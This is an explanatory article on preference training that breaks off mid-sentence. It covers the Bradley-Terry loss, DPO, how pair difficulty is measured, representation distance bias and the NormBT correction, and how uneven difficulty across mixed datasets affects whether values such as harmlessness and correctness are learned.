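# How Uneven Difficulty in Preference Data Affects Which Values a Model Learns

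## How does a model learn values from pairs of answers, and what makes a pair hard?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between answers. This follows two earlier stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it continues to predict tokens, now in examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. After both stages, a model will usually follow instructions. Comparisons add information that the fine-tuning examples lack, which is what answers people would have liked less.

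Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The label may come from one person, the majority of several people, or an AI judge. In a dataset for harmlessness, the prompt might ask for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal as the chosen answer and the instructions as the rejected one. In a dataset for correctness, the answers might be two solutions to the same equation, and the chosen one has the right result. Harmlessness and correctness are examples of objectives, the values or qualities that developers want a dataset to teach.

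### From comparisons to scores

In the classical method developers first train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, the score (or reward) of an answer to a prompt. Nobody tells the reward model what the right score is. The data contain only pairs, and what connects pairs to scores is an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

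$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves all the chances the same.

For a preference pair, the reward gap is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The training loss on the pair, called the logistic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$. A gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a gap of 1 gives 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. If the model scores the rejected answer much higher, with a gap of −3, the loss is 3.05. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

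Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much the choice matters. If 95 people in 100 prefer a plain answer to one full of silly jokes, and 95 in 100 prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, both pairs should have a gap of about 3. Most datasets keep only one label for each pair instead of a hundred votes, so the model can infer how consistent people are only from similar pairs. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training on a pair the model already ranks correctly still widens its gap slightly.

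*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists further limits. The formula cannot represent ties. It assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, but people's preferences often violate this. It also combines every quality into one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer and a helpful but unsafe one must be scored on the same scale. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes some reward models that avoid this by returning a separate reward for each quality, such as correctness or verbosity. The single score remains standard, so the composition of a mixed dataset matters a great deal, because the score ends up reflecting whatever the mixture rewards most clearly.

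The reward model is only a means. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point. In symbols, with $\pi_\theta$ for the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy from before this stage, the aim is to maximize

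$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $D_{\text{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The procedure is expensive. As Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, point out, it means loading several models at once and tuning many settings.

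### Leaving out the reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target by a shortcut. The maximization problem above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn this equation round and it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r = \beta \ln \frac{p}{p_0} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

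Here $p$ is the probability of the answer under the policy and $p_0$ is its probability under the reference copy. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The remaining term is an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of $p/p_0$, the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. DPO puts the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards into the same logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

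Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen answer ten times as probable as it was, and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The reward gap is then 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that the chosen answer is preferred. A factor of ten is less than it sounds, because the probability of a whole answer is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens. At the first training step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has a gap of zero.

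The two routes share the Bradley-Terry assumption and the loss, and most of what follows applies to both. However, a reward model's parameters only have to distinguish between two answers, while those of a DPO model have to change how probable the model makes them.

### Why the datasets get mixed

A developer who wants a model with several good qualities could train on one dataset after another or on all of them together. Open developers usually pool their datasets, and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The researchers applied DPO with the same settings to five open preference datasets, one at a time. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programs, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the coding test HumanEval from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0%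 to 45.1%. A Qwen model of similar size showed no such loss, so the loss is not inevitable. TuluDPO, which pools more than seven sources, improved both scores on the Llama model. A filtered mixture drawn from all five datasets beat each single dataset on average for all eight models in the study, though filtering contributed to that result as well as mixing.

The companies behind the leading models mostly keep their preference data secret, so what outsiders know about mixing it comes from open datasets and models of modest size. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty that mixing creates for reward models: "good" means refusing in a safety prompt and step-by-step correctness in a coding prompt, and one model has to extract equally reliable signals from broad, easily separable cases and from fine distinctions. Whether it can depends on what makes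 the fine distinctions hard, and they are hard for different reasons.

### Four hard pairs

Some pairs are hard because people disagree about which answer is better. In one pair from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer gives a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Neither answer is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses this example, counts a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about the better answer and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair.

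Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, often assigning more than one cause to a pair. Differing preferences about length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, including pairs in which both answers refused and differed only in how they did so. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. Most of the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found looks systematic, so adding annotators would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

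**The answers look alike, and one contains a decisive error.** Liu and colleagues give two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ only in that one correctly calls the phenomenon superposition and the other wrongly calls it entanglement. A reward model based on Llama 3 scored them 4.48 and 4.47. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means a 50.2% chance of preferring the higher-scored answer, about the same as a coin flip. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one. Anyone who knows some physics would choose the right sentence at once, so the difficulty comes from how the model represents the two texts, not from disagreement among people.

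A pair can be hard because its label is wrong. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The reward model scored the incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one. The language model to be trained on the pair already favoured the correct answer, with an implicit reward gap of −5.5 relative to the label. Training on this pair works against something the language model already does well.

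**The model is too weak.** *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair whose prompt gives 62944725 + 438869736559012 and asks for the equation only. The chosen answer has the correct sum. The rejected answer misplaces the digits of both numbers and gets a different total. Another pair asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The labels are right and a competent judge would find both pairs easy, but the model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and long addition and Filipino are probably near the limit of what it can do.

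### Five ways to measure difficulty

When researchers call a pair difficult, they rarely know why it is difficult. They are relying on a number from one of several quite different procedures.

| Measure | How one obtains it | A hard pair has | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Several people judge the same pair | A low rate | Difficulty for the model where people find the choice obvious |
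| Rating gap | Subtract the quality ratings that people or an AI judge gave the two answers | A small gap | Mistakes of the judge |
| Representation distance | Compare the model's internal vectors for the two answers | A small distance | Wrong labels, and disputes over very different answers |
| Validation loss | Train a model on other pairs, then compute the loss on this one | A high loss | The reason why the pair is hard |
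| Reward gap under the current model | Subtract the scores that the model gives at this point in training | A small gap | Firm mistakes, if one ignores the sign |

Researchers have argued for most of these measures. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use the rating gap because the ratings already come with the data and require no extra work. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap in implicit reward and treats those with the smallest gaps as the hardest. All implicit reward gaps are zero when DPO starts, so this ranking needs a model that has already had some preference training. Deng and colleagues get one with little compute by first training a small model on a random sample.

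Whether a pair counts as hard can depend on whether the measure keeps the sign of the gap. Huang and colleagues' mislabelled pair has a gap of −5.5, so its logistic loss is about 5.5, which would put it among the hardest pairs in any dataset. Many selection methods, however, use the absolute size of the gap, and they would count the same pair as easy because 5.5 is large.

### Where the measures agree, and where they do not

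The best evidence that difficulty is a real property of pairs comes from Gao and colleagues. They used DPO to train four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. Across the resulting 40 runs, they tracked 300 test pairs from the same dataset and recorded each pair's learned step, the earliest step after which the implicit reward gap stayed above 0.4 (a preference chance of about 60%). The test pairs were never part of the training data, so a late learned step cannot simply mean that the pair came up late in training. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

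Computing a learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they used validation loss as a substitute that takes less computation. Averaged over runs, the two measures correlate at 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928 for the four models. This high correlation is partly expected, because both measures come from the implicit reward gap of a DPO model trained on the same kind of data. A pair whose gap grows slowly will cross the threshold late and end with a high loss. The correlation justifies the substitution, but the two measures are not independent evidence of a pair's difficulty.

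The order may also be consistent because all 40 runs used the same dataset. A pair that goes against the dataset's usual pattern should be learned late in every run, whatever the model. The pairs that Gao and colleagues print from a second dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, fit this explanation. In the three easiest, the rejected answer is written in the voice of an excitable child who giggles and bounces, and the chosen answer is sober. In one of the three hardest, a question about World Cup tickets, the *chosen* answer gushes in much the same voice, and the rejected answer is a plain "Yes." In another, the task is to punctuate a title, and the chosen answer does so and then praises the Alaskan coast. Such labels may well be wrong, as the researchers suspect, but mislabelling can hardly explain the hard pairs as a group, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not improve the trained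 model. These labels are also exceptions to the pattern in the easy pairs. If this explanation is right, a pair's difficulty depends partly on the other pairs in the dataset, and the same pair could become easier or harder in a different mixture, though the 40 runs do not test this.

Agreement is much weaker outside this family of measures. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then compared the groups on GPT-4's ratings, a separate reward model's scores and answer length. The difficult pairs tended to have longer answers and more negative gaps, but the groups overlapped so heavily that none of these measures could replace validation loss. Deng and colleagues found a similar mismatch on UltraFeedback. The gap according to an external reward model correlates only weakly with the implicit gap of a DPO model, and some pairs with a large positive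 implicit gap are ranked firmly the other way by the external model. Yet the implicit gaps of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model correlate strongly. The same pairs are therefore hard for related models trained alike, but a judge's ratings are a poor guide to which pairs those are.

The rating gap is the most readily available measure of a pair's difficulty. Pang and colleagues report that about half of the pairs in both UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and Argilla's dataset (7,000) have a rating gap below 1.0. The judge therefore saw little difference in quality in these pairs, but they are not necessarily hard to learn. Some will be near-ties with an arbitrary label, while others may contain a difference that the model learns easily but that barely affects the judge's rating, such as length.

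A pair's difficulty also depends on how complex the prompt is. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured prompt complexity by sampling several answers to the same prompt and computing how much their perplexity varies (perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model). This measure is indirect, but it correlated at 0.68 with three people's complexity ratings of 500 prompts. It hardly correlated with the rating gap (0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on a second dataset, OpenAssistant). A demanding question, for example, can still have one very good answer and one useless one. Both prompt complexity and the rating gap mattered for results. An ordinary DPO model's win rate against its starting point was 22.2 percentage points higher on simple prompts with clear preferences than on complex prompts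 with unclear ones. At the same rating gap, win rates differed by up to 15 points between prompts of different complexity.

A reward model learns little about how much annotators agreed when its dataset reduces several votes to one label. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the averaged five-point helpfulness ratings of HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between its predicted scores for the two answers in new pairs. The average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they were deeply split, with strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 where most of them had called the pair a tie. The model separated ties from preferences fairly well but barely separated contested preferences from shared ones, so nobody could recover the agreement rate from its scores.

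### The datasets are not equally hard

All this matters more because the mix of hard and easy pairs differs between objectives, as the audit by Djuhera and colleagues shows. They used an independent reward model to score both answers in every pair of the five datasets. The datasets range in size from about 10,700 prompts in HelpSteer2 to 272,898 pairs in TuluDPO. They also differ in origin. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, people rated those in HelpSteer2, and the rejected program in Code-Preference-Pairs is a correct one with bugs added on purpose.

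In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs, while the share was higher in the code dataset. The score gaps varied widely in TuluDPO, UltraFeedback and ORPO (a general-purpose mixture of 44,218 pairs), and the chosen answer scored clearly higher in many pairs. In HelpSteer2 the gaps clustered around zero, so most pairs there contain two answers of similar quality. HelpSteer2 also had the vaguest prompts. An AI judge rated 35% of them average or worse, while it rated more than three quarters of the prompts in each of the other datasets good or excellent.

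Some of the 20 to 30% of pairs where the scoring model disagreed with the label must be labeled correctly, so that figure is not the rate of wrong labels. Djuhera and colleagues got a similar result with a second reward model, but reward models share weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 of them on pairs with subtle errors, the best averaged about 70% correct, and a leading one fell to 46.6%, below chance, when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The audit is more reliable for comparing datasets, since the same model scored them all, though that model may judge some kinds of text better than others.

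A pair can be easy because the two answers differ greatly in the value at issue, or because some other feature shows which one was preferred. By the audit's measure, code looks like the easiest of the five, since the chosen program usually wins. But code is hard by representation distance, which Xie and colleagues measured on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They found the smallest distances in the reasoning category, which includes code, and much larger ones in safety and chat. The two findings concern different pairs, and the way the code dataset was made may explain part of the contrast. Its correct programs come with inline explanations, while nothing in the buggy versions points out the bugs, so a reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly from the comments without detecting any bugs.

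In a common kind of safety pair, one answer is a refusal and the other is harmful. The two lie far apart in the model's representation, and the first few words are often enough to distinguish them. In the correctness pairs that Liu and colleagues built, a single word can determine which answer is correct. Suppose a developer trains one model with one loss on 50,000 correctly labeled pairs of each kind, so that the two objectives have nominally equal weight. If the safety pairs are mostly easy and the correctness pairs mostly hard, which objective does the model learn?

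## Which pairs change a reward model most in a single training step?

Equal numbers of safety and correctness pairs do not guarantee that the two objectives have equal influence. In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of pairs and computes the negative gradient of each pair's loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would reduce that loss fastest. It then averages these negative gradients and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction of the average. Pairs with longer gradients count for more in the average, whichever objective they belong to.

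### Prediction error and sensitivity

Write $d$ for the reward gap of a pair and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, and the chain rule splits its negative gradient into two factors:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \left(1-\sigma(d)\right) \cdot \nabla_\theta d$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. It is 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3, 0.5 for a pair with equal scores, and 0.95 for a pair with a gap of −3. The loss therefore gives more weight to hard pairs, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as "a form of implicit hard-example mining". The error keeps rising towards 1 as the model ranks a pair more firmly the wrong way, so the handbook is mistaken in saying that pairs with similar scores have the largest gradients. Wrong labels also get nearly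 the maximum error, as with Huang and colleagues' mislabelled pair, which has a gap of −5.5 and an error of 0.996.

If the error were the only factor, subtle correctness pairs would change the model more than obvious safety pairs. But the second factor, $\nabla_\theta d$, which is the sensitivity of the reward gap to the parameters, tends to be larger for obvious safety pairs.

The sensitivity is easiest to see in the final scoring layer. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers, and the scoring layer multiplies this vector by its weights $w$ and adds a constant to get the reward. The constant cancels in the gap between the two rewards, leaving $d = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ is the vector for the chosen answer and $h_r$ is the vector for the rejected one. The gradient of $d$ with respect to $w$ is $h_c - h_r$, and the length of that vector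 is the representation distance. So for the scoring layer, the length of a pair's gradient is its prediction error times its representation distance. Hong, Lee and colleagues published this formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), before Xie and colleagues made it the centre of their analysis.

The scoring layer holds only a tiny fraction of the parameters. In the rest of the network, sensitivity depends on how differently the two answers' vectors respond to a small change in the network. Xie and colleagues show that if this difference is at most a constant times the representation distance, the sensitivity is also at most a constant times that distance. The assumption could fail, because two answers may have almost the same vector and still respond differently, so the researchers also measured how sensitivity relates to distance. In gemma-2b-it,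 a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the sensitivity of all parameters together correlated with representation distance at 0.928. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.682 at the start of reward training and 0.932 after some training. Distance is a good stand-in for sensitivity in these two models, though less so early in the Llama model's reward training.

### A worked example

If a reward model gives equal scores to the two answers within a safety pair, and does the same within a correctness pair, both pairs have an error of 0.5. In this example, the safety pair compares a refusal with harmful instructions, and its representation distance is 4. The correctness pair compares two solutions that differ in one line, and its distance is 1. The scoring-layer gradient has a length of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the safety pair and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the correctness pair.

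The effect on the gaps is even more uneven. With a learning rate $\eta$, a step on the safety pair adds $0.5\,\eta\,(h_c - h_r)$ to the weights, which widens the pair's own gap by $0.5\,\eta \times 4^2 = 8\eta$. The distance is squared because the update is proportional to the difference vector, and the gap is the dot product of the weights with that same vector. A step on the correctness pair widens its gap by only $0.5\,\eta \times 1^2 = 0.5\eta$. The safety pair's gap therefore grows 16 times as much, even though both gaps started at zero.

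A larger error on the correctness pair could not make up for this, because the error never exceeds 1. Even if the model were completely wrong about that pair, the pair's gradient would have a length of 1, half that of the undecided safety pair.

The safety step's effect on the correctness pair depends on the angle $\alpha$ between the two pairs' difference vectors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when only the scoring layer changes, a step on one pair changes the reward of any other answer in proportion to the inner product of that answer's vector with the trained pair's difference vector. In the example, a step on the safety pair changes the correctness gap by $2\eta \cos\alpha$. If the difference vectors point the same way, perhaps because both chosen answers are more carefully worded, the safety step widens the correctness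 gap four times as much as the correctness pair's own step does. If they are at right angles, the safety step leaves the correctness gap unchanged. If $\cos\alpha$ is below −0.25, a step on both pairs together narrows the correctness gap.

So a long gradient does no harm by itself. The model learns distant pairs faster, and this slows its learning of close pairs only where the two conflict. Xie and colleagues analysed the lengths of gradients and left their directions for future work, so their measurements show how unequal the pairs' influence is but not how often the pairs conflict.

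### Measured gradients

To isolate the effect of representation distance, they binned pairs by reward gap, so that pairs in the same bin had nearly the same error. Within each bin, gradients grew steadily with representation distance.

Xie and colleagues then compared the four categories of RewardBench, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Its 2,985 pairs contrast a good answer with a bad one (Chat), a great answer with a good one (Chat-Hard), a refusal with compliance with an unsafe request (Safety), or a correct answer with an incorrect one in mathematics and code (Reasoning). The two answers in a pair had the most similar representations in Reasoning, which also had the smallest average gradients. They call this effect representation distance bias.

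One of their examples is a close pair of programs that differ in a single letter. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss preferred the wrong one. The task is to write a function in the programming language Go that returns the largest prime factor of a number *n* that is not prime. The correct program goes through the divisors *j* of *n* and checks whether *j* is prime. The incorrect one checks whether *n* is prime, so it always returns 1.

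These models learned by stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient (with some momentum from earlier steps). Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of recent gradients. But Adam rescales only the average of the pairs' gradients, so it cannot make up for a pair's small share of that average.

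### Dividing the distance out

The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running average of the representation distance, updated after each batch to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The algorithm treats the weight as a fixed number, so training cannot lower the loss by moving the two vectors apart just to shrink the weight. The network already computes both vectors to score the answers, so the weighting adds negligible computation.

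Suppose the running average in the worked example is 2.5. The safety pair then gets a weight of 0.625 and the correctness pair a weight of 2.5, so both scoring-layer gradients have a length of 1.25. The safety pair's gap still changes by $5\eta$ and the correctness pair's by only $1.25\eta$. NormBT reduces the ratio between these changes from 16:1 to 4:1, rather than to 1:1, because it cancels only one of the two factors of distance.

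They tested the method on the two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each: Unified-Feedback, which pools several open datasets, and the Skywork set, a curated collection. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data and base model | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b | Ordinary | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 |
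| | NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 |
| | NormBT | 96.93 | 49.78 | 84.19 | 76.93 |
| Skywork, gemma-2b | Ordinary | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 |

Reasoning scores improved by 3 to 8 points in all four settings, compared with baselines whose learning rates were carefully tuned. Each row is a single training run, but repeating the comparison with five random seeds per loss, on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, gave a similar gain of 5.16 points (standard error 2.13). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

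Chat-Hard scores hardly changed, although telling a great answer from a good one also sounds like a fine distinction. After training on Unified-Feedback, both models scored around or below chance on Chat-Hard with either loss. Gemma-2b scored 33 points higher when trained on the Skywork data. NormBT changes how far each pair moves the parameters but not the content of the pairs, which evidently mattered far more for Chat-Hard. With the Skywork data, the Llama model also lost 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety.

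Among RewardBench pairs that models ranked correctly with only one of the two losses, NormBT had its clearest advantage where the representation distance was small, which supports the proposed mechanism. NormBT also helped gemma-based reward models pick the best of up to 402 answers to a prompt. A larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback judged those picks, so the result shows closer agreement with that dataset rather than with people directly.

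Several ablations (runs with one component changed or removed) test whether something simpler would do. All used gemma-2b and Unified-Feedback:

- Without the running average, Reasoning fell to 65.04, ten points below the ordinary loss. Distances shift a good deal during training, so dividing by the raw distance also changes the size of the steps.
- Measuring the angle between the two vectors instead of their distance gave 75.37, no better than the ordinary loss.
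- Normalizing the vectors before the scoring layer gave 73.22, presumably because it equalizes the vectors' lengths and not the distances between them.
- Gradient clipping, which caps the length of a whole batch's gradient, gave 77.96, nearly half of NormBT's gain.

The clipping result deserves more weight than the researchers give it. Clipping doesn't change each pair's share of a batch's update, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding very large steps. With only one run per variant, though, the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance.

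The gain on code did not carry over to RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues' harder set of pairs with subtle errors. NormBT raised accuracy on mathematics from 54.04% to 55.81%, but accuracy on code stayed at chance, 50%, under both losses. Larger gradients evidently did not help these models recognize such bugs.

Hong and colleagues discourage extreme rewards with a regularizer that penalizes a batch whose rewards do not sum to zero. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its strongest setting raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, from 47.8 to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, fell from 88.4 to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at 70%. The model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. On the same benchmark, NormBT shows a similar but smaller shift, gaining 3.0 points on hard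 pairs and losing 0.8 on easy ones.

Strengthening updates for close pairs can also amplify arbitrary labels. Two answers can be close because they differ in one decisive detail, or because they are near-duplicates and the label is arbitrary. If the running average is 2.5, a near-duplicate pair with a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of about 25. Under the ordinary loss, representation distance bias usefully suppresses such pairs. Xie and colleagues used curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that noisier datasets may need more care. HelpSteer2 might be one such dataset, since most of its pairs contain two answers of similar quality.

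### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how much better the chosen answer is, and developers have tried adding this rating to the loss. *Llama 2* (2023) introduced a margin $m$ inside the logistic function, making the loss $-\log \sigma(d - m)$. With a margin of 3 for "significantly better", a pair with equal scores has an error of 0.95 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the standard loss by the margin, giving $-m \log \sigma(d)$, which triples the gradient of a strongly preferred pair.

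Neither version changes the second factor, and both can make the imbalance worse. If annotators call the refusal in the worked example "significantly better" and the correct solution "slightly better", the ratio of the scoring-layer gradients grows from 4:1 to about 5:1 with the margin inside and to 12:1 with the margin outside. If they rate both preferences as strong, the ratio stays at 4:1.

The results are mixed. In the Unified-Feedback runs, putting the margin inside the loss lowered the Reasoning score for both base models, to 72.98 and 69.97. Putting it outside the loss raised the score to 78.09 and 72.81, but lowered Chat-Hard by 2 and 4 points. In the 70-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained, the inside margin left the RewardBench average unchanged at 91.5, and the outside margin raised it to 92.7. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) use the outside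 margin for this reason.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared both margins with soft labels, which turn each preference strength into a target probability such as 95% or 75%. It used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. The inside margin had the best overall score in four of the twelve comparisons, the outside margin in five and soft labels in three. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped the margin that Meta had invented, because it helped less as the data grew. It also filtered out pairs with similar answers, which presumably removed many of the pairs that NormBT is meant to give more weight.

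Label smoothing, the remaining baseline, lowers the target for the recorded choice from 100% to, say, 90%, which subtracts 0.1 from every pair's error. Xie and colleagues suggest that it hurts close pairs in particular, whose gradients are already weak, citing a fall in the Reasoning score from 75.41 to 72.28 with gemma-2b. But smoothing doesn't change the ratio between the gradients of two pairs with equal errors. With the Llama model, the Reasoning score also rose slightly, from 71.70 to 72.52.

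### Language models trained with DPO

DPO has the same first factor, which is equal for all pairs at the first step because every gap starts at zero. Pairs therefore differ only in sensitivity, which depends on more than representation distance. Razin and colleagues show that a change in the implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers contain, even when training leaves the network's representations fixed.

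In an experiment with paraphrases, they trained models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, using four fixed phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. When they replaced these with other phrasings of the same meaning, reward models with a scoring layer still ranked every pair correctly, while models that used the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. In DPO, a pair's influence on other pairs therefore depends on shared wording as well as shared meaning, so we should not expect dividing by representation distance to balance the objectives there. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses a further problem in DPO, where training on two answers with similar internal vectors can lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as that of the rejected one.

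### Tasks, values and larger models

RewardBench groups its pairs by task. Its Safety category roughly corresponds to harmlessness and its Reasoning category to correctness, but no category covers honesty, and neither training set separates its pairs by objective. The bias depends on the distance between the two responses in a pair, not on their subject. Two refusals that differ only in tone would form a close pair about harmlessness, while a correct proof and a page of nonsense would form a distant pair about correctness. Whether a value gets weak updates therefore depends on how its dataset was built.

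The experiments give some evidence about whether safety pairs had more influence than they needed. NormBT reduces the weight of distant pairs, yet Safety scores changed by between −1.1 and +2.5 points. In these models, training could give obvious pairs less influence without lowering Safety scores much.

Larger models may not need the correction. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss on fewer than 7,000 pairs. It scored 97.9 on Reasoning, its best category, and 80.3 on Chat-Hard, its worst. This is possibly because a stronger network already places a correct program and a buggy one farther apart, but Xie and colleagues measured distances only in models of 2 and 3 billion parameters.

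More curated data can make up for the bias even in a small model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as a Bradley-Terry reward model on 26 million curated pairs. It reached a RewardBench average of 93.0, compared with 81.5 for NormBT on 80,000 pairs. Quantity alone does not explain the difference, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an earlier version brought almost no gain. The curators also searched for pairs like those their current model got wrong, which probably raised the share of hard pairs.

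The imbalance also shrinks during training, because the prediction error falls for pairs the model has learned. In the worked example, the safety pair's scoring-layer gradient drops below 0.5 once its gap exceeds 1.95, which corresponds to the refusal having about an 88% chance of being preferred. If the distances have not changed and the model is still undecided about the correctness pair, that pair then has the longer gradient.

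## When several values are trained together, which is learned first, and do the others catch up?

Developers teach a value with thousands of preference pairs, so how fast a model learns it depends on the combined updates from all of them. Im and Li (2024) gave the first formal account of this for DPO in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They argued that a model learning several behaviours at once makes the fastest progress on those whose preferred and non-preferred examples lie far apart in its internal representation.

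### Distinguishability

Im and Li studied a much simpler task than writing answers. The model reads a statement and replies Yes or No to indicate whether it would say it. To teach agreeableness, for example, the chosen reply is Yes for statements about treating people with kindness and No for statements about enjoying arguments. Every pair contains the same two replies, and only the statement varies.

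The network turns the prompt into a vector just before its last layer. The average vector for statements that call for a Yes is $\mu_+$, and the average for those that call for a No is $\mu_-$. The distinguishability of the behaviour is the distance between these averages, $D = \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert$.

Distinguishability resembles the representation distance of the previous section, but it compares two groups of prompts rather than the two answers in one pair. In the Yes-or-No task, the last-layer gradients of individual pairs start out roughly equal in length, because a normalization step keeps the statements' vectors at similar lengths. Behaviours differ in how much these gradients cancel. A Yes statement moves the weights along its own vector and a No statement moves them against its own, so the part the two vectors share cancels in the sum, leaving almost nothing if the two groups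 overlap almost completely.

The first theorem limits how far the last layer's weights $W$ can move in $t$ steps when only that layer learns. In terms of $D$, the learning rate $\eta$ and DPO's setting $\beta$, it comes to

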